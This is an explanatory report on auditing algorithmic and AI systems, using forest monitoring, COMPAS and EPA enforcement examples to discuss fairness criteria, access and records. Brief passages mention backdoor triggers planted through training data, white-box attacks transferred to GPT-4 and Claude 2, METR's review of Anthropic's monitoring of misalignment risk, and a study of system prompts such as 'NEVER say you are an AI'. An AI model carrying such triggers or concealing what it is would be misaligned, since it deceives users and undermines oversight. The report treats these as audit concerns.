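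Ogada's claim is too sweeping, since communities in the Amazon and Indonesia fly drones themselves to record illegal miners or contest land grabs. But he is right that asking permission means little if the researchers will install the cameras anyway. It also matters whom they ask, because a headman's permission at Corbett would have come from a man, and many of the men liked what the cameras did to the women.

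### How auditors discover harms

Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) argue in *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* that the usual categories of surveillance, bias and opacity cover only a small share of the ways algorithms affect people and ecosystems. An auditor who looks only for these will miss the rest, so the audit has to involve people who can describe a harm in their own terms.

Interviews are the best way to find harms that nobody thought to list. No list of AI harms would have included "women sing more quietly", but women mentioned it when Simlai asked about their days in the forest. Interviews are slow, and what they reveal depends on whom the auditor talks to and who else is listening. At Corbett, the department's staff would have described a wildlife programme, and the husbands would have said it was useful. The auditor should speak to women without their husbands present, and to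 villagers without an official in the room.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is harmless unless the auditor has checked that people know how to complain and can do so safely. Badola told The Independent that villagers had made no such complaints since the cameras arrived in 2006, and asked whether people wouldn't have come forward if the claims were true. Simlai gives two reasons why they might not have. The department regards some of the marginalised villages as encroachments, so if a woman from one of them complained, officials would first ask what she was doing in the forest. Many villagers also have worse problems, such as losing their land. Other records may be more useful to an auditor. After the 2017 photograph, villagers objected by burning cameras, so a list of destroyed equipment might have led an auditor to the right village.

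Incident reports differ from complaints in that the person filing one doesn't have to accuse anyone. A guard could record that a memory card went missing, or that people ran when a drone came over. As described earlier, hospital incident reports revealed the omitted doses that two teams of experts had failed to list. But staff are unlikely to report their own misconduct, so people outside the organisation also need a way to file reports.

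Workshops let affected people question the deployer and each other. When herders feared that cameras on a mountain could see into their homes, Sharma's team showed them the actual images, which reassured them. Deliberative mapping is a more formal method in which specialists and citizens appraise the same options together, using numerical scoring and discussion. Researchers in Britain used it to compare ways of disposing of radioactive waste. The forest-alert agency could show villagers a map of a year's flags and ask them to mark orchards, storm damage and clearings that the system missed. Private interviews should come before any workshop, though, because workshops favour confident speakers and few people would describe, in front of their neighbours, what happened to the woman in the photograph.

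### An environmental justice approach

Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, propose a way to organise the search for unintended harms. They borrow from environmental justice, a movement and research field concerned with who bears environmental damage, whose experience counts and who takes part in decisions. They argue that an algorithm is part of a larger system of people, nature and technology, and that its harms often arise from the links, or "couplings", between the three.

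A social-ecological coupling links people and nature, as when women gather firewood in a forest. A social-technological coupling links people and machines, as when a camera makes people fall silent. An ecological-technological coupling links machines and nature, as when a data centre draws water from a river. The harm at Corbett involved the first two couplings, because the cameras made the women fall silent and their silence changed how they met tigers. Testing the cameras alone or studying the tigers alone would miss this harm.

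Rakova and Dobbe turn the idea into a grid of questions for auditors. Does the system affect people's access to water, food or energy? Whose knowledge counts as data? Could bias arise outside human populations? An auditor might apply the last question to a wildlife classifier by checking whether the classifier overlooks a rare species.

They make three recommendations:

- Broaden the inputs of an audit and open up its outputs. The auditor should take evidence from people with different kinds of knowledge, and the report should set out uncertainties and several options instead of a single verdict.
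- Give people meaningful access to redress. Anyone the system affects, including people who never chose to use it, needs a way to report a harm, contest a decision and obtain a remedy.
- Evaluate impact in a particular place and through the relationships there. Satellite images and local people describe a forest at different scales, and research in Nepal found that local knowledge itself varies with gender, literacy and caste.

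For the forest-alert agency, redress might mean that a farmer can challenge a flag by telephone and claim compensation for lost days of replanting. This recommendation would change more for the people affected than the other two, which tell the auditor more but don't oblige the agency to act on what the auditor learns.

One drawback of this approach is that its questions come without thresholds, so an auditor must turn the answers into criteria before reaching a finding. Another is that a report presenting many options lets a reluctant deployer pick the easiest. Rakova and Dobbe also repeat a warning about "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to make a project look legitimate. They leave practical application to future work, so their paper offers no evidence that an audit using the grid finds more harms than one based on good interviews.

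### Whether to count the system's own footprint

People disagree about whether an audit should count an AI system's environmental effects as harms of the system or leave them to others. These effects come from mining metals for chips and from the electricity and water that data centres use.

Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, want audits to include harms from producing AI systems. Over 70 percent of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 40,000 or more of the miners are children. Workers in low-income countries label training data under poor conditions. If auditors examine only what happens after launch, they may call a system ethical even though its production did serious damage. Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, add that assessing environmental and ethical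 problems separately hides how they are connected. The pursuit of ever larger models raises emissions and also prices most researchers out of the field, but a carbon study usually reports only the emissions, and a fairness audit usually reports neither effect. The case for including these harms is especially strong for an environmental agency, because environmental damage is one of its concerns.

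The main objection is that these harms aren't specific to AI. The same cobalt goes into laptops, and supply chains already have their own inspectors and certificates. These harms are also hard to trace and measure. Intel needed more than four years to understand its own supply chain of over 19,000 suppliers, and a regional forest agency cannot trace the chips in a rented server. Thomas and colleagues concede that no agreed method exists for measuring AI's carbon footprint. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* notes that some analyses expect AI to bring a net climate benefit, while others expect growing use to cancel any savings. An auditor with 20 days might spend ten of them on a poor estimate of emissions and never examine the orchards.

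Thomas and colleagues reply that the overlap with other industries is a reason to build on existing supply-chain checks, and that AI adds burdens of its own, such as the energy used for training. Their reply answers the claim that these harms are irrelevant, but it doesn't show that one auditor would be competent to investigate both a mine and a forest classifier.

It is reasonable to divide these harms by what the deployer can measure and change. The forest-alert agency can ask its vendor how much electricity the classifier uses, whether a smaller model would do, and how often the hardware needs replacing. Suppose the computing uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year and each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, for a total of 1.2 tonnes. If all 132 fruitless trips fell within that year and each covered 80 kilometres in a truck that emits 0.25 kilograms per kilometre, they produced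 about 2.6 tonnes. In this invented case, correcting the orchard error would prevent more emissions than switching off the computer. For a deployer that runs a very large model on every image, the computing could easily emit more than the trips.

For mining and labour, the agency can require the vendor to supply existing certificates, and the auditor can state that the audit team did not check them. These harms should have their own heading in the report. If the auditor combined all harms and benefits into one total, the carbon stored in a rescued forest could appear to offset a child's work in a mine or a farmer's lost season.

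## Choosing the criteria a system is judged against

People who agree that a system should be fair often disagree about whether it is. To judge this with evidence, an auditor has to turn fairness into an audit criterion by choosing a measure, a comparison group, a threshold for how large a gap is acceptable, and a tolerance for gaps that chance or unusual circumstances could explain. Any of these choices can change the audit's conclusion.

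### From a value to a test

The simplest example is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to judge whether hiring tests discriminate. The rule uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. New York City also requires this measure for automated hiring tools. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (2024) generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 80 percent, for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of "adverse impact". For example, if an employer selects 30 of 60 men and 12 of 40 women, the selection rates are 50 and 30 percent. The women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, which is below the threshold.

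Much of the four-fifths rule's text covers when regulators may depart from the threshold. If an employer hires 3 of 6 men and 1 of 4 women, the women's rate is half the men's, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal. Regulators may disregard a gap based on such small numbers, or consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same test elsewhere. A gap smaller than a fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice. If an employer keeps no records, regulators may infer adverse impact when a group is underrepresented in the job.

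An employer may keep a test that has an adverse impact if it can show the test is valid, for instance that scores predict job performance. Regulators first look at the hiring process as a whole, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine its parts. A résumé-screening model that rejects most women could therefore go unexamined if later interviews favour women.

The invented forest-alert agency agreed earlier that no more than a third of flags on small farms may be false. This criterion has a measure and a threshold but no comparison group. A system with 60 percent false flags everywhere would fail it despite treating all farms alike, while one with 30 percent false flags on small farms and 5 percent elsewhere would pass. If the agency cares about equal treatment, it needs a comparison, such as a rule that the share of false flags on small farms may be at most 1.25 times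 the share elsewhere. The agency's own system, with 55 percent false flags on small farms and 15 percent elsewhere, fails both criteria, but each of the two example systems would pass one and fail the other.

Many values have no such test yet, so an auditor can't check a system against them. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that regulators have specified fairness in rules like this one, but much research on AI safety still relies on the view that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

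### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, became the best-known case of two criteria giving opposite verdicts on one system. It scores defendants from 1 to 10. Through a public records request, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and they explain their analysis in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They kept the scores from before trial, counted anything above 4 as higher risk, and checked whether police had booked the person for a new offence within two years. These are their counts for Black and white defendants:

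| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica compared false positive rates, meaning the share of people who did not reoffend but had received a higher score from COMPAS. The rate was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people who did reoffend, COMPAS had given a low score to 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

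The developer, Northpointe, replied with a different criterion. Among defendants with a higher score, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white ones reoffended, so a higher score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a group of criminologists accused ProPublica of faulty statistics and tested a closely related criterion, calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Later accounts often describe Northpointe's criterion as calibration too, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity if one group's higher scores are mostly 5s and 6s and the other's are mostly 9s and 10s.

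There are good reasons for both criteria. A defendant who would not have reoffended does not deserve to be more likely to get a high risk score than a similar defendant of another race. But a judge needs a given score to mean the same thing for everyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that a judge who knew that a score of 7 meant different odds for different groups would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently by race.

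Some critics also objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low. Raising it would not have ended the dispute, since Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed substantially at a cut-off of 7. A low cut-off can also be reasonable. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

Both sides had records of arrests, not of who had actually committed crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, every figure in the table is distorted.

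### Why the criteria conflict

The two sides could both be right because of an identity that links the measures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the property being predicted, such as reoffending. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flags that are correct. TPR, the true positive rate or recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags. FPR is the false positive rate.

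The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are real cases, and the system flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so a precision of 80 percent means one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who are not real cases gives the false positive rate.

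If precision and recall are the same in two groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher base rate p must have the higher false positive rate. In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had matched its overall precision of 61 percent and overall recall of 63 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Equalizing precision and recall would therefore have left most of the gap that ProPublica reported.

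A developer could make both the false positive rates and precision equal, but only by letting recall differ, so that the system missed a larger share of real cases in one group. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered calibration together with two balance conditions, which require the two groups to have the same average score among people who are real cases and, separately, among people who are not. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and it can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those situations. The proof applies to scores from any source, so replacing the software with a panel of judges would not avoid the conflict.

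### Two forest districts

The forest-alert agency would have the same problem if it worked in two districts with 1,000 parcels each. Illegal clearing has taken place on 20 percent of parcels in the north and 5 percent in the south. Precision and recall are 80 percent in both.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels with illegal clearing | 200 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 40 |
| Missed clearings | 40 | 10 |
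| False flags | 40 | 10 |
| Parcels without illegal clearing | 800 | 950 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1.1% |

An inspector would find the system equally reliable in both districts, because four visits in five uncover illegal clearing in each. But a law-abiding landholder in the north is almost five times as likely to receive a pointless visit as one in the south. The agency will probably notice only the equal precision, because it can calculate that from its inspection reports alone.

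The agency could equalise the false positive rates by changing the threshold for a flag in either district, but both options have drawbacks. If a stricter threshold in the north cut false flags from 40 to 8 and correct ones from 160 to 100, lawful farmers would have about the same risk of a visit in both districts, but inspectors would miss 60 more clearings. A looser threshold in the south might raise correct flags from 40 to 45 and false ones from 10 to 48. The rates would again match, but only because inspectors would visit more lawful farmers in the south, with no benefit to those in the north.

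The choice of measure should depend on what happens after a flag. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy that gives people with high scores a heavy penalty and everyone else a light one. Among people who did not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a farmer loses ten days of replanting to a false flag, lawful landholders lose an average of half a day each in the north and a tenth of a day in the south. The false positive rate is the right measure for them. Villagers who depend on the forest have more reason to care about recall, because their loss comes from clearings the system misses. In some court programmes a high score brings support instead of punishment, so there too the people who lose out are those the system misses.

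### Clean Water Act enforcement

People who live near a polluting plant benefit from inspectors' attention to it, and the choice of criterion affects who gets that benefit. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied this in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, using prototype models for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Clean Water Act, a facility that discharges into surface waters needs a permit that limits what it may release, and it reports its own discharges, usually monthly. The EPA aimed to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance", the most serious class of violation, between 2019 and 2022, and asked university researchers whether machine learning could help it decide where to act.

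The initiative's target at first counted only facilities with individual permits, which states write for a single site. It left out facilities with general permits, which cover many similar dischargers, although 42 percent of sewage treatment plants had them. The discharge limits of the two types largely overlapped, yet the same kind of plant could fall inside the initiative in one state and outside it in the next, as a map of Virginia and North Carolina shows. Minorities made up 24 percent of residents on average in areas with general-permit facilities, compared with 17 percent for the small individual-permit facilities that dominated the initiative. Leaving out general permits therefore moved protection away from minority communities, although nobody seems to have intended that.

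General and individual permits had similar rates of significant noncompliance, about 30 percent, when missing reports were counted. Counting only discharge violations, the rate was about 3 percent for general permits and 10.5 percent for individual permits. That difference was a possible justification, but holders of general permits failed to submit reports far more often, and a plant that reports nothing can't show up as exceeding its limits.

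The next choice was what to predict. A facility falls into significant noncompliance over its discharges if it exceeds a limit by any amount four times within two consecutive quarters, or twice by a larger margin, which is 40 percent for pollutants such as nitrogen and 20 percent for toxic ones. Beyond that, the size of the excess makes no difference to its status. Benami and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a facility would be in violation and another, with the same 27 inputs, to predict by how much it would exceed its limits. They then simulated which 1,392 facilities the EPA would target with each model:

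| | Model predicting whether | Model predicting how much |
|---|---|---|
| Selected facilities actually in violation | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess (composite index) | 116 | 210 |
| Average minority share of nearby residents | 16.7% | 19% |
| Typical residents per square mile | about 400 | nearly 700 |

The models agreed on about half of the facilities. Among the rest, the model that predicted whether a facility broke the rule tended to select smaller plants in rural, whiter areas, while the model that predicted by how much tended to select heavier polluters in denser areas with more minority residents. The difference in minority share was modest, about two percentage points, and median income hardly differed. But the researchers found a shift in the same direction when they replaced the predictions with perfect knowledge of what each facility later did. In that case, 13.5 percent of the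 facilities selected for being in violation were in areas that the EPA's screening tool marks as vulnerable, compared with 18.7 percent of those selected for the size of the excess. Better predictions would not remove the difference, because it comes from the choice of what to predict.

A yes-or-no measure can hide large differences between violations, as it does for nitrogen. Among the individual permits in violation that reported nitrogen, one accounted for 40 percent of the total exceedance, while the half with the smallest exceedances together accounted for 1.8 percent. The EPA would get the same credit towards its target for bringing any one of them back within its limits. However, the total adds up the percentages by which permits exceeded their own limits, so the one permit didn't necessarily release 40 percent of the excess nitrogen. A small plant at ten times a low limit can release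 less than a large plant slightly above a high one. Benami and colleagues acknowledge that neither model measures actual damage to a river or the people beside it.

Counting violators has practical advantages, since a plant barely over its limit may be cheap to fix and a single rate is easy to report. But more than half of the permits in significant noncompliance were in that category because of unsubmitted reports, so the EPA could in principle have met its target by collecting the missing reports, without reducing pollution. The forest-alert agency would have a similar problem if it promised to halve the number of illegal clearings. Inspectors could meet the target by visiting farmers who had each felled half a hectare, because a ranch that had felled 300 hectares would count as only one case.

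### Whether an audit can be objective

These cases support the sceptical argument that an audit only expresses the politics of whoever chose its criterion, since somebody has to choose one, and the choice favours some people over others and cannot be settled by calculation. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues strengthens this argument, because when base rates differ, a critic can nearly always find a reasonable criterion that an imperfect system fails, and the system's owner can often find one that it passes.

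Recent events have also helped the sceptics. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC intends to rescind its own version, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, opposes the wider campaign against such tests, arguing that they protect qualified workers from screening software that rejects them for reasons unrelated to the job. Whether the same hiring figures count as evidence of discrimination could change from one administration to the next.

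People can disagree about which criterion to use, but once it is fixed, an audit's findings depend on evidence rather than opinion. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data and confirmed that COMPAS had unequal error rates but satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs in dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing program called AVOIR also supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. People who disagree about whether COMPAS is fair can accept both results. Similarly, the Justice Department's opinion changes what a regulator may do about an employer that selects women at 60 percent of the rate for men, but it doesn't change that figure.

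The purpose of a system rules out some criteria, though it may leave several that conflict. Statistical parity requires a system to flag the same share of each group, and Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting crime. It would also work badly in the two forest districts. If the agency assigned 125 of its 250 flags to each district, even a perfect classifier would miss 75 clearings in the north and send inspectors to 75 lawful parcels in the south.

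An audit can also reveal a choice that people made without realising it. In Stanford's *Algorithmic approaches for assessing pollution reduction policies can reveal shifts*, Benami says that writing the EPA's goal in a form a computer could use "forced a conversation about making implicit decisions explicit". Officials who direct inspectors by habit also favour some communities over others, but they leave no objective for an auditor to examine.

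This defence works only if the auditor records the criterion before testing, names the people who chose it and sets out the main alternatives. The decision itself belongs to somebody who answers for the system, after hearing from the people who bear each kind of error. At the forest-alert agency, the record might read:

- Value: Law-abiding landholders should face a similar risk of a pointless inspection wherever they live.
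- Measure and comparison: The false positive rate in the north, compared with the rate in the south.
- Threshold: The northern rate may be at most three times the southern one.
- Tolerance: The auditor reports a failure only if chance is an unlikely explanation for the excess.
- Who chose it: The agency's director, after meetings with farmers and forest villagers in both districts.
- Alternatives: Equal precision, which the system already achieves but which does nothing for lawful farmers in the north; and equal false positive rates, which the director rejected because inspectors would miss 60 more clearings there.

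With rates of 5 and 1.1 percent, the system fails. Farmers who think even three times the risk is too much can raise that with the director without disputing the auditor's figures.

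## Access, records and technical obstacles

Once the forest-alert agency's director has chosen a criterion, the auditor needs evidence to test the system against it. That evidence depends on what access the agency and its vendor will grant and which records they kept. For example, the agency's public list of alerts does not show which ones proved false, so nobody could calculate a false positive rate from it.

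### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs, but not the computation between them. At the forest-alert agency, the auditor could upload a picture of a felled orchard and learn whether the classifier flags it. With enough randomly chosen inputs, the auditor can also estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If 3,000 random images produce no failures, the failure rate on images of that kind is probably below one in 1,000, because a system that failed at that rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing no failures.

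Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the classifier assigns to each flag. An auditor who sees only the flags cannot distinguish a parcel that scored 51 percent from one that scored 99, even though a slight change in the light could make the first flag disappear.

White-box access lets the auditor examine everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the values it computes between input and output. The auditor can also use gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, and can fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. With gradients, the forest-alert auditor could calculate which small change to an image would remove a flag, instead of trying changes at random. The auditor could also look for a difference between orchards and forest in the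 classifier's activations. If no program can find one, the classifier has probably not learned to tell them apart.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how people built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have this access without being able to run the model. The forest-alert auditor learned from the vendor's datasheet that the training images included no orchards.

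According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, hired third parties grey-box access, regulators either white-box or grey-box access, and outsiders only black-box access.

### Studying a system from outside

Sandvig and colleagues compared five designs for auditing an internet platform. The first is a code audit, in which researchers read the program itself. Companies usually keep their code secret, and publishing it can help people who want to manipulate the system. The discussion site Reddit publishes most of its code but withholds the part that protects its votes from automated accounts. Even with the code, researchers may not be able to tell what a program does. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what Reddit's published ranking formula did, and some resorted to feeding it data to find out.

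In a user survey, researchers ask people what the platform showed them, or collect their search results with their permission. This doesn't disturb the platform, but people misremember and sometimes give the answers they think researchers expect. Researchers also have difficulty recruiting a sample varied enough to reveal discrimination and identifying the cause of any differences they find.

Scraping means using a script to send a platform many requests and save the results. A journalist at The Atlantic used it to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix. Scraping works well for public information, but as with a survey, it is hard to establish causes from the data because the researcher doesn't assign users to groups at random.

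The last two designs come closer to the old housing and résumé tests. In one, researchers write programs, known as sock puppets, that pose as users, and they vary one characteristic of these users at a time. In the other, a crowdsourced audit, they recruit people to carry out set tasks. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced version despite its cost, because in 2014 researchers whose programs broke a website's terms of service seemed to be at risk under US computer-crime law. In 2020, in a case brought by Sandvig and others, a federal court ruled that breaking such terms is not in itself a crime under that law. Sock puppets also put false data into a running system. A crowdsourced audit can avoid this, but only if people carry out the tasks as themselves.

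Unlike websites, environmental systems take much of their input from the physical world, so a conservation group can't test a forest-alert system with fake parcels of land. It can scrape the agency's published alerts, ask farmers whether an inspector came, and send volunteers to photograph both flagged and unflagged land.

Open data make outside audits much easier. Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) publishes its maps of clearing in the Amazon, and many of the satellite images behind them are also free, so anyone can lay a map over an image and see whether the trees have gone. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro called INPE's figures false and its director lost his job, but other scientists could check the figures themselves. INPE's analysts have traditionally drawn the maps by eye, but an outsider could check a classifier's map in the same way. Outsiders can't tell from the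 maps alone why inspectors went to one clearing and ignored another.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that it isn't. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter.
2. Some failures occur only on inputs that nobody would guess, such as a hidden trigger that somebody planted through the training data.
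3. Clean results therefore show that the auditor found no failure, but not that none exists.
4. White-box methods can find failures that black-box methods miss, because gradients direct the search.
5. Outputs do not reveal which component failed or why, so a developer may correct the auditor's examples and leave the underlying fault in place.
6. A rigorous audit should find serious failures and help people to correct them, so it needs more than black-box access.

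The first three steps are hard to dispute. The clean run of 3,000 images is evidence about images like those in the sample, but an illegal logger who has learned how to disguise a clearing will not pick images at random. The fourth step also has good evidence behind it. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models, then trying the results on the closed ones. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has managed a thorough analysis of a large model, so white-box access improves the search but does not guarantee that it finds everything.

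Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, argues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong and that engineers should find out why. An auditor who also sells repairs has a reason to find problems, or to find only those that can be fixed. She also says that black-box auditors don't have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get, which show how a system treated actual people.

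This reply is strong when a harm has already happened many times. Past inspection reports were enough to reveal the orchard problem, and the auditor confirmed it with test pictures, without examining the model's internals. But O'Neil relies on more than black-box access, since the deployer has to hand over historical data, much of which Casper and colleagues would count as outside-the-box. Historical data also contain no examples of failures that haven't happened yet. An auditor doesn't need to be able to repair a classifier, but the right remedy depends on the cause, as in the orchard and late-permit cases.

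*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, whatever is inside it. It makes sense for most deployers to start with black-box tests and good records, and to insist on white-box access where someone has a motive to defeat the system or where one rare failure would be disastrous. In either case, the audit report should state what access the auditor had, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because readers otherwise can't tell how far to trust a clean result.

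### Secrecy, security and privacy

Developers have reasons to limit access besides not wanting to be examined (a motive discussed in a later section). A competitor could profit from a leaked model or training set. Criminals could misuse a leaked model, and if the forest-alert agency's thresholds became public, loggers would know how small to keep a clearing to avoid detection. Inspection records also contain names, addresses and accusations that may be false.

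These objections are strong against publication but weaker against giving auditors confidential access. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard. The developer can provide an interface that lets auditors run white-box procedures on the model without being able to copy it. It can host auditors in a secure research environment on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. It can also bind auditors with contracts and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff may be a bigger risk than auditors, because rival companies keep trying to recruit them.

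None of these is a complete answer. Even a restricted interface can leak, because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Somebody also has to settle disputes about which requests are safe. On-site work is expensive for a small deployer whose vendor is on another continent, but it works better for private records. The forest-alert auditor could analyse the full inspection files in a room at the agency and take away only totals, provided that no total describes a single identifiable farm. If the agency instead deleted every location and farm size before handing the files over, it would protect the farmers' privacy but also hide that most false flags fell on small farms.

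A harder problem is what auditors may publish afterwards. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangers from advanced AI, encountered this at the developer Anthropic. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's internal report on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They agreed that the risk was low, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. METR's researchers also gained employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems that month (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). A second METR study, *Independent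 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. This time Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence was withheld, but they have to trust METR about what it contained.

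### The records an audit needs

Access is of little use to auditors if the deployer kept no records. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the features of a system, and of the processes around it, that make an audit possible, and they distinguish it from transparency and explainability. The forest-alert agency could be transparent by publishing a leaflet about its classifier, and the classifier could be explainable if it highlighted the pixels behind each flag. But if the software overwrote last week's alerts every Monday, nobody could audit it. Anyone the deployer lets in can audit a secret system that has complete logs.

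For each decision, an auditor ideally has five records. The table shows what the forest-alert auditor could not learn without each of them:

| Missing record | What the auditor cannot learn |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether a rise in false flags in June came from the weather or from an update that the vendor did not announce |
| Input | Whether the classifier misread a clear image or received a cloudy one, and whether it would give the same answer again |
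| Output | Which parcels the system left unflagged or ranked too low for a visit |
| Human override | Whether the software or the officer removed a parcel from the list |
| Outcome | Whether a flag was right |

The next section explains why outcomes are the hardest records to obtain. Overrides are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the classifier flags 100 parcels, the officer removes 20 that look like orchards, and inspectors find illegal clearing on 60 of the other 80. If nobody recorded the officer's changes, the auditor would conclude that 75 percent of the classifier's flags are right. The true figure could be anything from 60 to 80 percent, depending on how many of the 20 unvisited parcels were illegally cleared. The auditor also wouldn't know how much the result depended on the officer's experience, which would be lost if the officer retired.

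The records in the five files also need a common reference number. Without one, the auditor would have to match each alert to its inspection report by date and place, and would get some matches wrong.

According to Verma and colleagues, many organisations keep poor records because developers see documentation as slow and optional, especially when working on several projects at once. Outside healthcare and similar sectors, few rules have specified what to record, though the EU's AI Act now requires logs and technical documentation for high-risk systems.

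### Chains of components

A chain of components is harder to audit than a single model, partly because the error rates of the parts don't determine the error rate of the whole. Suppose the forest-alert system has four steps (classifying the image, checking for a permit, ranking the parcel and dispatching an inspector) and each goes wrong for 5 percent of parcels. The chain handles 95 percent of parcels correctly if the errors all fall on the same ones, but only 80 percent if they all fall on different ones. An auditor can't learn from four separate tests which case is closer to the truth, so somebody has to follow a sample of parcels from the satellite image to the inspector's visit. Aerospace auditors likewise test for faults at the level of the system where those faults arise.

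In their August 2026 review of audits that look beyond the model, Davis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interaction. Components interact within one system, as when the permit register feeds the forest-alert software. A system interacts with its surroundings, as when the officer decides whom to send. One AI system can also feed another, as would happen if the vendor had built its classifier on another company's general-purpose model. The review found that faults arising between AI systems received the least attention. Auditors tested the general-purpose model and the finished application separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

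Few of the 58 documents in the review measure how well a system's parts fit together. Six assess whether the connections between parts are compatible, five assess whether a process has all the parts it needs, and four assess whether somebody has clear authority over decisions. The claims in some audits go further than their measurements. For example, an audit of skin-cancer classification systems reported only figures for the models.

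The other main obstacle is that different organisations own different parts of an AI system. Nearly three quarters of the documents use an internal approach, and about a quarter involve outside vendors. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's reliance on partners for data and models limited what it and the auditors could check. Davis and colleagues reject intellectual property as an excuse for restricting access, because other industries have the same concern. The Medical Device Single Audit Program, for instance, gives regulators full access to the systems under audit.

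A component can also be just a page of text. Developers configure most language-model products with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 of these instructions from 88 commercial products and judged that about 40 percent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One prompt included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." An auditor who tested only the underlying model would miss these instructions.

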